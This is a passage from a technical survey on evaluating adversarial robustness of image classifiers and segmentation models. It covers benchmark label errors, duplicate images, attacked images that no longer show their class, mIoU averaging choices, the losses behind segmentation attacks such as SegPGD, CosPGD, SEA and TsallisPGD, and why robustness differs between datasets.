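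Some ImageNet classes have much worse problems than these averages suggest. Kisel and colleagues hired an expert to check the images in four classes of similar animals. Of the 50 validation images labelled "black-footed ferret", only one shows that species, and 40 show domestic ferrets. In the other three classes, the labels were right for 32% of the images labelled "polecat", 44% of those labelled "weasel" and 68% of those labelled "mink".

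Other classes overlap, although the organisers tried to choose classes that don't contain one another. "Tusker" covers both of ImageNet's elephant classes, and "laptop" and "notebook" now mean the same thing. Kisel and colleagues list 151 problematic classes in 48 groups. An attack that changes a prediction from "laptop" to "notebook" counts as a success, though few people would call the new answer wrong. Counting the successes in which both labels belong to the same group would show how much these groups inflate an attack's success rate.

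### What label errors do to the scores

Label errors change clean-accuracy scores more than the resulting rankings. Northcutt and colleagues ranked 34 ImageNet models before and after correcting the labels, and the order stayed almost the same. It changed sharply on the small group of images with a clear corrected label, where NASNet fell from first to 29th and ResNet-18 rose from last to first. The larger models had apparently learned to reproduce the dataset's labelling mistakes.

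Fewer researchers have measured the effect on robust accuracy. One useful resource is CIFAR-10H, which Peterson, Battleday and colleagues (2019) introduced in *Human uncertainty makes classification more robust*. It records how people's answers were distributed for each of the 10,000 CIFAR-10 test images. Zhang and Evans (2021), in *Understanding Intrinsic Robustness Using Label Uncertainty*, turned these answers into a score for each image:

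uncertainty = 1 − (share choosing the official label) + (share choosing the most popular other label)

If an image's official label is "cat" and 90% of people say "cat" while 10% say "dog", the uncertainty is 0.1 + 0.1 = 0.2. If 40% say "cat" and 60% say "dog", it is 0.6 + 0.6 = 1.2. More than 80% of the test images score below 0.1, and about 2% score above 0.7.

Zhang and Evans removed that 2% and retested the CIFAR-10 model that Carmon and colleagues had trained with half a million extra photographs. Clean accuracy rose from 89.7% to 90.3%, and robust accuracy at 8/255 rose from 59.5% to 60.4%. Robust accuracy would have risen to 60.7% if the model had failed on all 200 removed images, so the smaller rise means that it had failed on roughly 170 of them. Since the model fails under attack on about 40% of the test images, ambiguous labels explain very little of its failures.

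### Duplicate images

Accuracy on test images that also appear in the training set reflects memorization as well as learning. Barz and Denzler (2019), in *Do we train on test data?*, looked for near-copies in CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100. They used a network's features to find the most similar training image for each test image, and one person then judged the closest pairs by eye. They found that 286 CIFAR-10 test images and 891 CIFAR-100 test images had duplicates in the training set. When duplicates within the test sets are also counted, 3.25% of CIFAR-10 test images and 10% of CIFAR-100 test images have duplicates.

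The ciFAIR-10 and ciFAIR-100 test sets replace the duplicates in CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 with new pictures. The error rates of six ordinary networks rose by an average of 0.41 points on ciFAIR-10 and 2.73 points on ciFAIR-100. The networks' ranking stayed the same for CIFAR-100, and only two networks swapped places for CIFAR-10. Scores for single classes are less reliable. CIFAR-100 has 33 duplicates among its 100 cockroach test images, so a high score for cockroaches may depend heavily on memorization.

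The true number of duplicates is probably higher. Barz and Denzler mention another team's count of 8% for CIFAR-10. *Reducing Training Sample Memorization in GANs by Training with Memorization Rejection* (2022) reports that many near-duplicates remain in ciFAIR-10, possibly because the search considered only the closest training image.

Barz and Denzler didn't test robust models, but we can calculate a limit on how much the duplicates raised such models' accuracy. The CIFAR-10 network that Schmidt and colleagues trained classified 47% of attacked test images correctly. If it got all 286 duplicates right, its accuracy on the other 9,714 images would be 45.4%, so the duplicates added at most 1.6 points. For the top CIFAR-100 model on RobustBench, which scores 42.66%, the same calculation gives a limit of 5.6 points. The real effects are probably smaller, since most duplicates are not exact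 copies.

ImageNet's exact duplicates lower scores instead of raising them. Kisel and colleagues confirmed an earlier finding that 797 validation images are also in the training set, each with a different label there, so a model that has memorized the training label is marked wrong. Removing all exact duplicates raised the clean accuracy of EfficientNetV2, an ordinary ImageNet network, from 85.56% to 86.57%. If the same share of RobustBench's subset is affected, removing those images would raise Swin-L's robust accuracy by about one percentage point at most.

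### Attacked images that no longer show their class

An attack can change an image so much that its original label is no longer correct. RobustBench sets its perturbation budgets on the assumption that this doesn't happen. Bartoldson and colleagues tested this with their best CIFAR-10 model, which had 73.71% robust accuracy under AutoAttack at 8/255. They asked people to classify all 2,629 test images on which the model failed.

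Three members of the research team rated the images in batches of 100 in a web application. For each attacked image, they chose one of the ten classes and marked their confidence as low or high. They then did the same for the original images. GPT-4, an OpenAI model that accepts images as input, served as a fourth rater for the attacked images.

The three people classified about 64% of the attacked images correctly, and their average accuracy was 25% lower than on the originals. GPT-4 classified 1,160 images, or 44%, correctly. If the people had also been right on every attacked image that the model got right, their accuracy on the full test set would have been 90.46%, close to the ceiling that the team's scaling law predicts for any model.

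Bartoldson and colleagues then called an image valid if at least two of the four raters gave the right class, or if one rater did so with high confidence. This left 1,902 valid images and 727 invalid ones. For 39% of the invalid images, the model and most raters chose the same wrong class. Some of these images had clear features of a bird or a deer that were absent from the original. The rest didn't clearly show anything.

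Leaving out the invalid images changes the score as follows:

| | All images | Valid images only |
|---|---|---|
| Images in the test | 10,000 | 9,273 |
| Correct under attack | 7,371 | 7,371 |
| Model's robust accuracy | 73.71% | 79.49% |
| Estimated human accuracy | 90.46% | 96.46% |

The model's score rises by almost six points, twice the improvement over the previous record. But 1,902 of its 2,629 failures (72%) are on images that the raters could recognise. Invalid images make a perfect score on the benchmark impossible, but they are not the main reason that models do badly on it.

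### How far to trust the 727

Three raters from one team are too few for a precise count. They knew CIFAR-10 and the study's purpose well, and other people might recognise more or fewer of the images. If half of the 727 were recognisable, the model's score would be 76.5% instead of 79.49%. Bartoldson and colleagues acknowledge the small number of raters and put some of the images in an online quiz so others can check.

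The model's clean accuracy was 93.68%, so it had already misclassified 632 of the 2,629 images before the attack. The raters also got more than one in ten of the original images wrong. The 727 must therefore include some images that were unclear before the attack, so the figure is a poor measure of how many images the attack made unclear.

The study also checked only the images the model got wrong, and removing those can only raise the score. Some of the 7,371 attacked images that the model got right may be unrecognisable too. Borji (2026), in *A New Kind of Adversarial Example*, shows that this can happen. He made large, visible changes to images while keeping the model's answer correct. On CIFAR-10, the model stayed at 100% accuracy, while a separate network standing in for a human viewer fell to about 49%. A pilot with five people supported the result. Borji designed his changes for this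 purpose, and they are much larger than a normal attack's, so the problem should be rarer in AutoAttack's images. Even if 5% of the 7,371 were invalid, removing them as well would lower the score only from 79.49% to 78.6%.

A more serious limit is that all the images were attacked against one model. AutoAttack builds a new perturbation for each model, so an image made invalid by an attack on one model may stay clear when another is attacked. Bartoldson and colleagues suggest removing invalid images from the benchmark, but their list of 727 can't serve as a standard set of exclusions. They also cite earlier experiments in which images built against robust networks fooled people more easily than those built against ordinary networks. If so, the share of invalid images will probably grow as defences improve, and people will need to check the images again for each new record model.

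Later evidence on the main finding is mixed. *A Note on Implementation Errors in Recent Adaptive Attacks Against Multi-Resolution Self-Ensembles* (2025) describes showing a lecture audience CIFAR-100 images attacked at 8/255. Given a short list of classes, the audience mostly chose the same ones as the attacked model, labeling a house as a road and the sea as a mountain. This supports the idea that an attack within the standard budget can change what people see, but the test was informal and used only a few examples.

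Robust models and people may not usually make the same mistakes. Reznik and colleagues used an image generator to produce 1,008 pictures on which two robust ImageNet models strongly disagreed, and asked 60 people to choose between the two models' answers. Each model matched people's choices about as often as guessing would (48.6% to 51.3% of the time) on pictures designed to separate it from another model. The majority choice of the other participants matched a person's choice at least 85% of the time. The pictures were generated rather than slightly altered photographs, so they can't be used to estimate how many AutoAttack images are invalid.

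A visible change can also leave an image's class clear. Zimmerli and colleagues laid geometric patterns over images from Imagenette, and six people still classified more than 93% of them correctly at every difficulty level.

None of these studies repeats the CIFAR-10 count with independent raters. Until one does, the score on all 10,000 images should stay the main result, with the score on valid images reported beside it. A new human check should use raters from outside the team and include a random sample of the attacked images that the model classified correctly. Raters should also see the original versions, to help distinguish images that the attack spoiled from those that were already unclear.

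## Scoring attacks on segmentation datasets

A classifier's prediction for an attacked image is either right or wrong, but to score an attacked segmentation model, a researcher must choose which pixels to attack, which to score, how to resize the images and how to average the IoU. These choices can change a score by more than the gap between two competing defences.

### Which pixels the attack targets

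An attack tries to cause errors only at the pixels included in its loss. Many researchers leave background pixels out of both training and scoring. Croce and colleagues argue that this is unrealistic under attack, because an attacker has no reason to avoid the background. Detecting a car on an empty road can be as dangerous as failing to detect a real one. They therefore train their models with background as an ordinary class.

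Adding a background class barely changes a model's performance on the other classes. On ADE20K's 150 named classes, an ordinary model trained without background had a pixel accuracy of 80.4%, and one trained with background as the 151st class had 80.2%. Both had an mIoU of 43.8%. Including background in the score lowered the second model's accuracy to 75.5% and its mIoU to 41.1%, so scores with and without background aren't comparable.

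In Cityscapes, by contrast, researchers usually leave void pixels out of training, the attack and the score. A Cityscapes model has no output for "void", so it assigns each of these pixels one of the 19 scored classes, but these predictions don't affect mIoU.

Halmosi, Mohos and Jelasity (2024), in *Evaluating the Adversarial Robustness of Semantic Segmentation*, followed both customs to compare their results with earlier ones. Most of their attacks targeted background pixels on VOC but skipped void pixels on Cityscapes. The attacks that search for the smallest successful perturbation also skipped the background on VOC. This puts them at a disadvantage whenever the VOC score includes background, because they did not target most of the scored pixels.

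An attacker may not have the true labels. *SegPAR* (2026) describes an attack that uses only the model's predicted labels and may change only a small number of pixels. The attack is designed to change as many of the model's original predictions as possible, and the researchers use the true labels only for the final score. If the model had already mistaken a sheep for a cow, the attack could correct the error, and the correction would count as a success during the attack.

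### Which pixels count in the score

Suppose 74 of an image's 100 pixels are background and the other 26 show a bird. An attack makes the model label every pixel as background. Pixel accuracy is still 74%, although the model has missed the only object. If the score excludes background pixels, accuracy is 0%.

This example uses the proportions of VOC, where Halmosi and colleagues found that background covers 74% of the validation pixels. They adversarially trained a PSPNet and attacked it at 8/255. Its robust accuracy was 39.25% with background pixels included and 8.15% without them.

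The same model recognised objects poorly even before the attack. Its clean accuracy was 79.26% over all pixels but 40.59% over object pixels, which implies that it labelled about 93% of background pixels correctly. Labelling every pixel as background would have scored 74%, only five points less than the trained model.

Leaving out the background creates the opposite problem, because background pixels mislabeled as objects no longer count as errors. If an attack makes the model label all 100 pixels in the example as bird, accuracy is 26% with the background and 100% without it. A paper on VOC should therefore report both scores.

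### Resizing, cropping and tiling

Halmosi and colleagues attacked whole images. They reduced Cityscapes images to 1024 × 512 pixels and scaled VOC images until one side was 512 pixels long. They describe this as the longer side in their main text but the shorter side in their supplement. A 500 × 334 photograph would become 512 × 342 if they scaled by the longer side, and about 766 × 512, with more than twice as many pixels, if they scaled by the shorter.

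Croce and colleagues resized VOC images to 512 × 512 and attacked the central 473 × 473 pixels. This crop removes a border that makes up 15% of the resized image, so an object near the edge may be partly or entirely missing from the test.

Gu and colleagues divided each image into overlapping tiles, attacked the tiles, and averaged the predictions where they overlapped. The averaging makes predictions more accurate, but the overlap makes the attack less realistic because a pixel in two tiles can receive two different perturbations. The attacked tiles might then not fit together into a single image.

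They also averaged each prediction with the one for the mirrored image, but only for unaltered images. This raises the clean score but not the robust score, so the attack appears more damaging than it was.

These details can change a score by several points. DDC-AT, an older adversarially trained PSPNet, has a published clean mIoU of 75.89% on VOC. Halmosi and colleagues downloaded the model and measured 67.53% on whole images. They could reproduce published values by copying the original procedures, so the eight-point difference comes from the evaluation.

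### Two ways to average IoU

In 2007, the VOC organisers scored segmentation by averaging the accuracy of each class. A model could raise its score by drawing objects too large, because this measure doesn't penalise false positives. *Revisiting Evaluation Metrics for Semantic Segmentation* (Wang, Berman and colleagues, 2023) reports that the organisers switched to mIoU in 2008.

For each class c and image n, let TP be the number of pixels that the model correctly labels as c, FP the number that it wrongly labels as c, and FN the number of pixels of class c that it misses. The usual score, pooled mIoU, adds up these counts over all N images before dividing:

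pooled mIoU = (1/C) · Σ_c [ Σ_n TP_cn / Σ_n (TP_cn + FP_cn + FN_cn) ]

Here C is the number of classes. Per-image mIoU calculates a score for each image and then averages the scores:

per-image mIoU = (1/N) · Σ_n [ (1/C_n) · Σ_c TP_cn / (TP_cn + FP_cn + FN_cn) ]

The inner sum covers only the classes that count for image n, and C_n is the number of these classes.

Suppose one image contains a bird of 50 pixels and another a bird of 2 pixels. Under attack, the model still labels the large bird perfectly but misses the small one. The pooled IoU for birds is 50/52, or 96%, because the large bird counts 25 times as much as the small one. The per-image IoUs are 100% and 0%, which average 50%.

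Sizes vary even more in real datasets. Wang and colleagues show a Cityscapes car whose side mirror covers about 2,000 pixels and a more distant car that covers about 1,000. Missing the mirror would lower the pooled IoU for cars more than missing the entire distant car.

Per-image mIoU has its own bias towards classes that appear in many images. In VOC, nearly every image contains background, while few contain sheep. Wang and colleagues therefore also propose averaging the per-image IoUs within each class, then averaging across classes. For datasets that mark individual objects, they estimate an IoU for each object. They divide a class's false positives among its objects in proportion to their size, because a pixel wrongly labelled "car" can't be matched to a particular car.

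Changing how scores are averaged hardly altered the ranking of 15 ordinary models tested on 12 datasets without attacks, but it can matter far more when models are attacked.

### Classes that are absent from an image

Most VOC images contain only one or two of the 20 object classes. If a class is missing from both the image and the prediction, its IoU is 0/0, which is undefined. Per-image mIoU therefore needs a rule for such classes.

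Wang and colleagues skip every class that is missing from the true labels, even if the model predicts it. The false prediction still lowers the score, because the affected pixels count as errors for their true class. Other rules give very different results. Suppose an image has 90 background pixels and 10 dog pixels, and an attack makes the model label the dog as a cat. The background IoU is 100% and the dog IoU is 0%.

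| Rule for VOC's other 19 classes | Calculation | mIoU of the image |
|---|---|---|
| Skip classes missing from the true labels | (1 + 0) / 2 | 50% |
| Skip classes missing from both the labels and the prediction | (1 + 0 + 0) / 3 | 33% |
| Count all of them as 0 | 1 / 21 | 5% |
| Count those missing from both as 1, and cat as 0 | 19 / 21 | 90% |

The formula printed by Halmosi and colleagues divides by the total number of classes, C, and gives no rule for classes absent from an image. They must have skipped absent classes in practice, because their ordinary models have per-image scores of about 70% on unaltered VOC images. Counting absent classes as 0 would give about 10%, and counting them as 1 would give over 90%.

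Pooled mIoU avoids this problem as long as every class appears somewhere in the test set. The problem can return when a researcher tests a slow attack on a few dozen images, because a rare class may not appear in any of them.

Per-image scores can also be used to measure the worst cases. Wang and colleagues suggest averaging only the lowest 1% or 5% of image scores for each class. On PASCAL Context, a dataset with more detailed labels than VOC, their models averaged 46% to 60% within classes, but even without an attack, every model scored 0% on the worst 1%. An attack paper that reports this measure therefore needs to include the clean value for comparison.

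### Ten attacks on models once thought robust

Halmosi and colleagues tested 22 adversarially trained models on VOC and Cityscapes, using ten attacks with a perturbation budget of 8/255. Four attacks came from an early version of SEA. Halmosi and colleagues designed two others, which resemble PGD but compute their steps with Adam, an optimiser normally used to train networks. The remaining four search for the smallest perturbation that causes a given amount of damage, so the team cut down any perturbations that exceeded the budget. For each image, they kept the most damaging result.

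The table shows the PSPNet models' pixel accuracy before and after the attacks. "Half" means half of the images in each training batch were attacked, and "all" means every image was.

| Training | VOC, clean | VOC, attacked | Cityscapes, clean | Cityscapes, attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 91.85% | 0.00% | 93.09% | 0.00% |
| DDC-AT, half | 91.42% | 0.00% | 92.80% | 0.01% |
| PGD, half | 91.23% | 0.51% | 92.52% | 0.03% |
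| SegPGD, half | 88.19% | 0.19% | 91.77% | 0.01% |
| PGD, all | 79.26% | 39.25% | 83.83% | 51.45% |
| SegPGD, all | 79.12% | 46.15% | 83.32% | 69.84% |

Every model trained on batches in which half the images were attacked fell to about zero, although earlier papers had reported some robustness for these methods. Gu and colleagues had already found that DDC-AT's mIoU on VOC fell from 28.46% under 10 steps of PGD to 10.51% under 100 steps. Halmosi and Jelasity (2023), in *On Evaluating the Adversarial Robustness of Semantic Segmentation Models*, had also broken the DDC-AT model trained on Cityscapes. Some of their attacks disrupted the network's internal features as well as its final output. They concluded that DDC-AT had only made the model's gradients less useful to an attacker.

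The evidence against SegPGD training is a little weaker. Gu and colleagues' trained models weren't public, so Halmosi and colleagues trained their own with the original code. On VOC, their PSPNet had a clean mIoU of 51.59%, almost 24 points below the published 75.38%. The evaluation procedure accounted for only about eight points for DDC-AT, so the retrained model was probably worse than the original. On Cityscapes, the clean scores were much closer to the published ones, and the retrained model still fell to 0.01% accuracy under attack.

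Training only on attacked images gave the PSPNets some robustness but made them much worse at ordinary segmentation. On VOC, the clean mIoU of the PGD version was 24.31%, compared with 68.87% for the ordinary model. Croce and colleagues also trained only on attacked images, but their models started from a robust ImageNet classifier and avoided most of this loss. Their smaller model had a clean mIoU of 72.09%, almost the same as an ordinary model of the same design.

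One of the two Adam-based attacks tended to do the most damage to ordinary models, while the SEA attacks worked better on the most robust ones. An attack developed on ordinary models may therefore be the wrong one for testing defences.

### Small objects disappear first

The smaller robust model from Croce and colleagues seems far better than the PSPNet trained entirely on SegPGD images when they are compared on pooled mIoU, but the two are level on per-image mIoU. The table gives the VOC results from Halmosi and colleagues.

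| | Croce and colleagues' smaller model | PSPNet, SegPGD, all |
|---|---|---|
| Pooled mIoU, clean | 72.09% | 23.27% |
| Per-image mIoU, clean | 74.07% | 36.10% |
| Pooled mIoU, attacked | 32.79% | 5.88% |
| Per-image mIoU, attacked | 13.20% | 13.31% |
| Pooled mIoU, attacked, without background | 43.14% | 4.98% |
| Per-image mIoU, attacked, without background | 7.31% | 3.59% |

For Croce and colleagues' model, the two averages nearly agree on unaltered images but differ by almost 20 points under attack. Halmosi and colleagues explain this by object size. The model keeps much of its accuracy on large objects, which dominate the pooled counts, but misses small ones, which lowers the scores of many individual images. Their example masks support this explanation, since the attacks erase small birds completely but leave much of a large bird intact.

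The per-image tie between the two models is partly due to the background. In an image with one object, background provides half of the per-image score but only one twenty-first of pooled mIoU. A model that protects little except the background therefore does relatively well on the per-image average. Without background, Croce and colleagues' model scores twice as high as the PSPNet.

The last row of the table needs some caution because removing the background also lowered the per-image score of Croce and colleagues' model on unaltered images, from 74.07% to 42.29%. The score should have risen, as the pooled score did, because false alarms on the background no longer counted. This could be because the scoring program still counted background as a class with an IoU of 0 whenever the model labelled part of an object as background, which would halve the score of an image with one object.

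The way they combined the attacks may also exaggerate the gap between the two averages. For both averages, they chose the attack with the lowest mIoU on each image. This minimizes the per-image average, but a different choice of attacks could have lowered the pooled score further.

Even so, pooled mIoU alone can hide the loss of small objects. A driving model that still segments the nearest truck but misses distant pedestrians could have a fairly high pooled score. Reporting the per-image average as well requires no further attacks, because the program has already counted the correct and incorrect pixels in each image.

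### Why cross-entropy makes a weak attack

An attack that maximizes cross-entropy keeps increasing the loss on predictions that are already wrong. This doesn't matter when attacking an image classifier, which makes only one prediction per image, but in segmentation the misclassified pixels come to dominate the search for a perturbation.

The gradient of cross-entropy with respect to the model's score for class k is p_k − 1 if k is the true class and p_k otherwise, where p_k is the model's probability for class k. With two classes, the gradient's size is proportional to 1 − p, where p is the probability of the true class. A correctly labeled pixel with p = 0.9 therefore has a relative influence of 0.1, while a misclassified pixel with p = 0.01 has 0.99, almost ten times as much, although the attacker has nothing left to gain from it.

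The total loss can therefore grow without limit as the model's confidence in the same wrong labels increases, even if every other pixel is still classified correctly.

### SegPGD and CosPGD

SegPGD, the attack by Gu and colleagues, gives correctly and incorrectly classified pixels different weights. At step t of T, it multiplies the loss of correct pixels by 1 − λ and the loss of incorrect ones by λ, where

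λ = (t − 1) / (2T)

In an attack of 100 steps, the weights on correctly and incorrectly classified pixels are 1 and 0 at the first step, 0.75 and 0.25 at step 51, and almost equal at the end. If the weight on the incorrectly classified pixels stayed at 0, some of them would return to their correct labels as the perturbation changed, so the attack gradually increases it.

In *CosPGD*, Agnihotri, Jung and Keuper (2023) object to SegPGD's sharp division between correct and incorrect pixels. With two classes, a pixel is correct if its true class has a probability of 0.51 and incorrect if it has 0.49. SegPGD weights these two pixels very differently early in the attack, although the model is almost equally unsure about both.

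CosPGD instead multiplies each pixel's cross-entropy by the cosine similarity between the model's vector of class probabilities and the label vector, which has 1 for the true class and 0 for the rest. This weight equals p, the probability of the true class, divided by the Euclidean length of the probability vector. With two classes, it falls smoothly from 0.99 at p = 0.9 to 0.72 at 0.51, 0.69 at 0.49 and 0.11 at 0.1. The same idea works for tasks where predictions aren't simply right or wrong, such as estimating how far each pixel moves between two video frames.

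### The three losses in SEA

Croce and colleagues' ensemble, SEA, runs a separate attack with each of three losses.

- The Jensen-Shannon divergence measures how far the model's probabilities are from the true label. It has an upper limit, and its gradient shrinks to zero as p approaches zero, so confidently misclassified pixels lose their influence automatically.
- Masked cross-entropy ignores every misclassified pixel. This concentrates the attack on what remains, but pixels can switch back and forth between right and wrong.
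- Balanced masked cross-entropy does the same and also gives more weight to rare classes, in order to lower mIoU.

Croce and colleagues derive the weights for rare classes from an upper bound on mIoU. A class's IoU is at most TP / (TP + FN), the share of the class's pixels that the model labels correctly, because removing false positives from the denominator cannot lower the fraction. If class s has N_s pixels in the dataset, each correctly labelled one adds 1/N_s to this share.

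An attacker can therefore lower the bound by attacking one image at a time and weighting each pixel of class s by 1/N_s, where N_s is the number of pixels in that class. If cars cover a thousand times as many pixels as bicycles, each bicycle pixel gets a thousand times the weight of a car pixel. Croce and colleagues count these pixels in the training set.

For pixel accuracy, SEA picks the most damaging of the three attacks for each image. For pooled mIoU, it chooses the attacks by searching over the whole test set. The accuracy and mIoU in a SEA result may therefore come from different sets of attacked images.

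All three attacks need useful gradients. Unlike AutoAttack, SEA has no gradient-free attack, so it could overrate a defence that hides its gradients. As a partial check, Croce and colleagues attacked a less robust ADE20K model and tested the perturbations on their robust one at 8/255. The robust model's accuracy fell from 69.1% to 63.1%, compared with 33.3% under SEA. A larger drop from the transferred attack than from SEA would have suggested that the model was hiding its gradients.

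### What TsallisPGD adds

Matyasko, Lou and colleagues (2026), in *TsallisPGD*, use a loss with an adjustable parameter, q:

L_q = (1 − p^(1−q)) / (1 − q)

The loss's gradient is the cross-entropy gradient multiplied by p^(1−q). As q approaches 1, this weight approaches 1 for every pixel and the loss becomes ordinary cross-entropy. With a smaller q, misclassified pixels get much less weight. For two classes, a pixel has the most influence when p = (1 − q)/(2 − q), which is 0.75 for q = −2 and 0.5 for q = 0.

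The table shows a pixel's influence under several losses, calculated from their formulas for two classes. The numbers are comparable only within a column, because PGD uses the sign of the total gradient, not its scale.

| Probability of the true class | Cross-entropy | SegPGD, halfway | Masked cross-entropy | Jensen-Shannon | Tsallis, q = −2 | Tsallis, q = 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 (correct) | 0.10 | 0.08 | 0.10 | 0.03 | 0.07 | 0.09 |
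| 0.6 (correct) | 0.40 | 0.30 | 0.40 | 0.12 | 0.09 | 0.24 |
| 0.4 (wrong) | 0.60 | 0.15 | 0 | 0.15 | 0.04 | 0.24 |
| 0.1 (wrong) | 0.90 | 0.23 | 0 | 0.11 | 0.001 | 0.09 |
| 0.01 (wrong) | 0.99 | 0.25 | 0 | 0.02 | almost 0 | 0.01 |

No fixed value of q was best for every dataset, model and budget, so TsallisPGD changes q during the attack. It starts at q = −2, which focuses the attack on confident, correct predictions, and increases q in equal steps to 1. Matyasko and colleagues chose this schedule from six candidates, using images they kept out of the final comparison.

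TsallisPGD had the best average rank of six attacks, at 1.38 for accuracy and 1.57 for mIoU. Masked cross-entropy came second for accuracy, at 2.43, and CosPGD came second for mIoU, at 2.57. The ranks are averaged over 21 settings, made up of seven models on Cityscapes, VOC and ADE20K with three budgets each.

Ranks don't show how large the differences are, so the next table lists these results beside those of Croce and colleagues for the same robust VOC model. Each attack ran for 300 steps, except SEA, which ran for 300 steps on each of its three losses.

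| Attack | Tested by | Accuracy, 8/255 | mIoU, 8/255 | Accuracy, 12/255 | mIoU, 12/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CosPGD | Croce and colleagues | 77.8% | 47.3% | 56.6% | 26.4% |
| CosPGD | Matyasko and colleagues | 73.1% | 40.1% | 34.6% | 12.6% |
| SegPGD | Croce and colleagues | 74.2% | 41.4% | 45.3% | 15.8% |
| SegPGD | Matyasko and colleagues | 73.0% | 39.1% | 35.9% | 11.6% |
| TsallisPGD | Matyasko and colleagues | 72.8% | 39.0% | 30.7% | 9.7% |
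| Balanced masked cross-entropy | Croce and colleagues | 77.4% | 38.4% | 36.9% | 6.7% |
| SEA | Croce and colleagues | 71.7% | 34.6% | 28.1% | 5.5% |

CosPGD and SegPGD do much better in the newer tests. Matyasko and colleagues gave every attack the adaptive step size and shrinking budget that Croce and colleagues had used only for their own losses. At 12/255, this lowered accuracy under CosPGD by 22 points. Much of SEA's original lead over CosPGD therefore came from its search method, and less from its losses. When both use the same search method, TsallisPGD lowers accuracy by only 0.2 points more than SegPGD at 8/255, but by 5.2 points more at 12/255.

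The comparison by Matyasko and colleagues also omits balanced masked cross-entropy, the only loss in SEA designed to lower mIoU. On this model, that loss lowers mIoU more than TsallisPGD does at both budgets, although it leaves more pixels correctly classified.

TsallisPGD is a good choice when a researcher can run only one attack and cares most about pixel accuracy. SEA remains the stronger test on this model, but it takes three times as much computation. Adding TsallisPGD to SEA as a fourth attack would take only a third more computation than SEA alone and could never raise the ensemble's measured accuracy.

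## Why robustness differs between datasets

Adversarial training works much better on some datasets than on others. The MNIST network of Mądry and colleagues kept 89.3% accuracy under attack at ε = 0.3, while their CIFAR-10 network kept only 45.8% at a much smaller ε of 8/255. Without an attack, CIFAR-10 is only slightly harder than MNIST, and the best accuracies on the two datasets differ by less than three percentage points.

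CIFAR-10 images have about four times as many pixel values as MNIST images, far more shades between black and white, and classes such as cat and dog that look alike. Any of these could explain the gap in robustness, so researchers have tried to change one property at a time.

### Equal clean accuracy, unequal robustness

Ding and colleagues began with the two imaginary problems described earlier, in which an image's class depends on either one random value or the average of all of them. In both problems, the best classifier makes no mistakes on unaltered images, but an attack at 8/255 fools it on about 6% of CIFAR-sized images in the first problem and at least 92% in the second.

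The 92% is a conservative lower bound, and almost every image in the second problem is vulnerable. The average of 3,072 random values has a standard deviation of about 0.005, and the attacker can shift it by about 0.031, or six standard deviations.

Two datasets can be equally easy to classify but differ greatly in how hard they are to defend. This can happen when a reversible mapping turns the images of one dataset into those of the other. The best possible clean accuracy is the same on both, because a classifier can undo the mapping. But the mapping can change the distances between images, and an attacker's budget limits how far an image can be moved, so the same budget can allow stronger attacks on one dataset than on the other.

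Ding and colleagues also proved that if images are spread evenly over all possible pixel values and divided into ten equally common classes, an ℓ2 change of 0.5 is enough to fool even a perfect classifier on at least 94% of images.

Real images are not spread out like this. When every MNIST pixel was rounded to 0 or 1, a network trained with a method that proves its robustness had 97.65% clean accuracy and a guaranteed error of at most 3.00% under attack. On the original MNIST, the same method could guarantee only an error of at most 37.70%.

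### Changing the pixel values but not the picture

The team then made MNIST more like CIFAR-10, and CIFAR-10 more like MNIST. They smoothed the digits by averaging neighbouring pixels, which adds grey around the strokes. They saturated the CIFAR-10 photographs by pushing each value x towards black or white:

new value = ½ + ½ · sign(2x − 1) · |2x − 1|^(2/p)

At p = 2 the image stays the same. At p = 8, a pixel value of 0.4 becomes 0.17 and 0.6 becomes 0.83. At infinite p, every value becomes 0 or 1. People can still recognise the objects in these images, so the labels stay the same.

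Ding and colleagues trained new networks on each version and tested them on images changed in the same way. They attacked the networks using PGD, with 40 steps and a maximum perturbation of 0.3 on MNIST, and 10 steps and a maximum of 8/255 on CIFAR-10.

| Version | Clean accuracy, ordinary training | Clean accuracy, adversarial training | Robust accuracy, adversarial training |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, rounded to 0 or 1 | 98.5% | 98.9% | 98.1% |
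| MNIST, original | 99.3% | 99.2% | 95.1% |
| MNIST, smoothed over 5 pixels | 99.0% | 98.7% | 89.6% |
| MNIST, smoothed over 8 pixels | 99.0% | 97.9% | 83.1% |
| CIFAR-10, p = 1 (greyer) | 93.8% | 77.5% | 33.0% |
| CIFAR-10, original (p = 2) | 95.0% | 85.4% | 43.2% |
| CIFAR-10, p = 4 | 93.8% | 80.4% | 64.0% |
| CIFAR-10, p = 8 | 93.3% | 80.4% | 78.1% |
| CIFAR-10, p = 16 | 92.9% | 79.9% | 79.4% |
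| CIFAR-10, rounded to 0 or 1 | 80.3% | 80.0% | 79.7% |

Saturating CIFAR-10 at p = 8 lowers the accuracy of ordinary training by less than two points but raises robust accuracy by 35 points. The classes, the number of images and the network are the same in both rows, so they cannot explain the increase.

Arithmetic supports the last row. If a program rounds each value before passing the image to the ordinary network, no change of 8/255 can affect the result, so robust accuracy is exactly 80.3%. The rows for p = 4 to 16 are less certain because they depend on a ten-step attack, and a stronger attack might lower their accuracy.

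Smaller changes to the images also affect robustness. Gamma correction, a common way to brighten or darken photographs, raises each pixel value to a power γ. Ding and colleagues tried five powers from 0.6 to 1.4 on CIFAR-10. Ordinary networks were about equally accurate on all five versions, but the robust accuracy of adversarially trained networks varied widely. A likely reason is that gamma correction changes local contrast. The difference between values of 0.1 and 0.2 becomes 0.13 at γ = 0.6 but 0.065 at γ = 1.4, so an attack with the same budget can hide more of the shadow detail in the darker version. Two collections of similar photographs could therefore give different robustness scores just because their exposure differs.

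The team used Fashion-MNIST to test a harder task. An ordinary network reached 92.7% accuracy on clean images, while an adversarially trained one reached 81.2% on clean images and 65.3% under attack. The team then replaced each picture with a black-and-white drawing of its edges. The drawings were harder to classify because they contain less information, so ordinary accuracy fell to 88.3%, but they were easier to defend, and accuracy under attack rose to 86.6%.

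### Room for the attacker and distance between classes

These experiments keep the task fixed, but smoothing and saturation each change several properties of the images at once. Ding and colleagues tested two of these properties as possible causes of the differences in robustness.

The team concluded that the amount an attacker can change pixel values doesn't explain the differences in robustness between datasets. A value at 0 or 1 can move in only one direction, which halves its range. If all 3,072 values in an image are at 0 or 1, the volume of allowed perturbations shrinks by a factor of 2^3072. To test whether this matters, the team let the attack push values below 0 and above 1. Robust accuracy fell only from 79.7% to 79.4% on fully rounded CIFAR-10 and from 98.1% to 96.1% on rounded MNIST.

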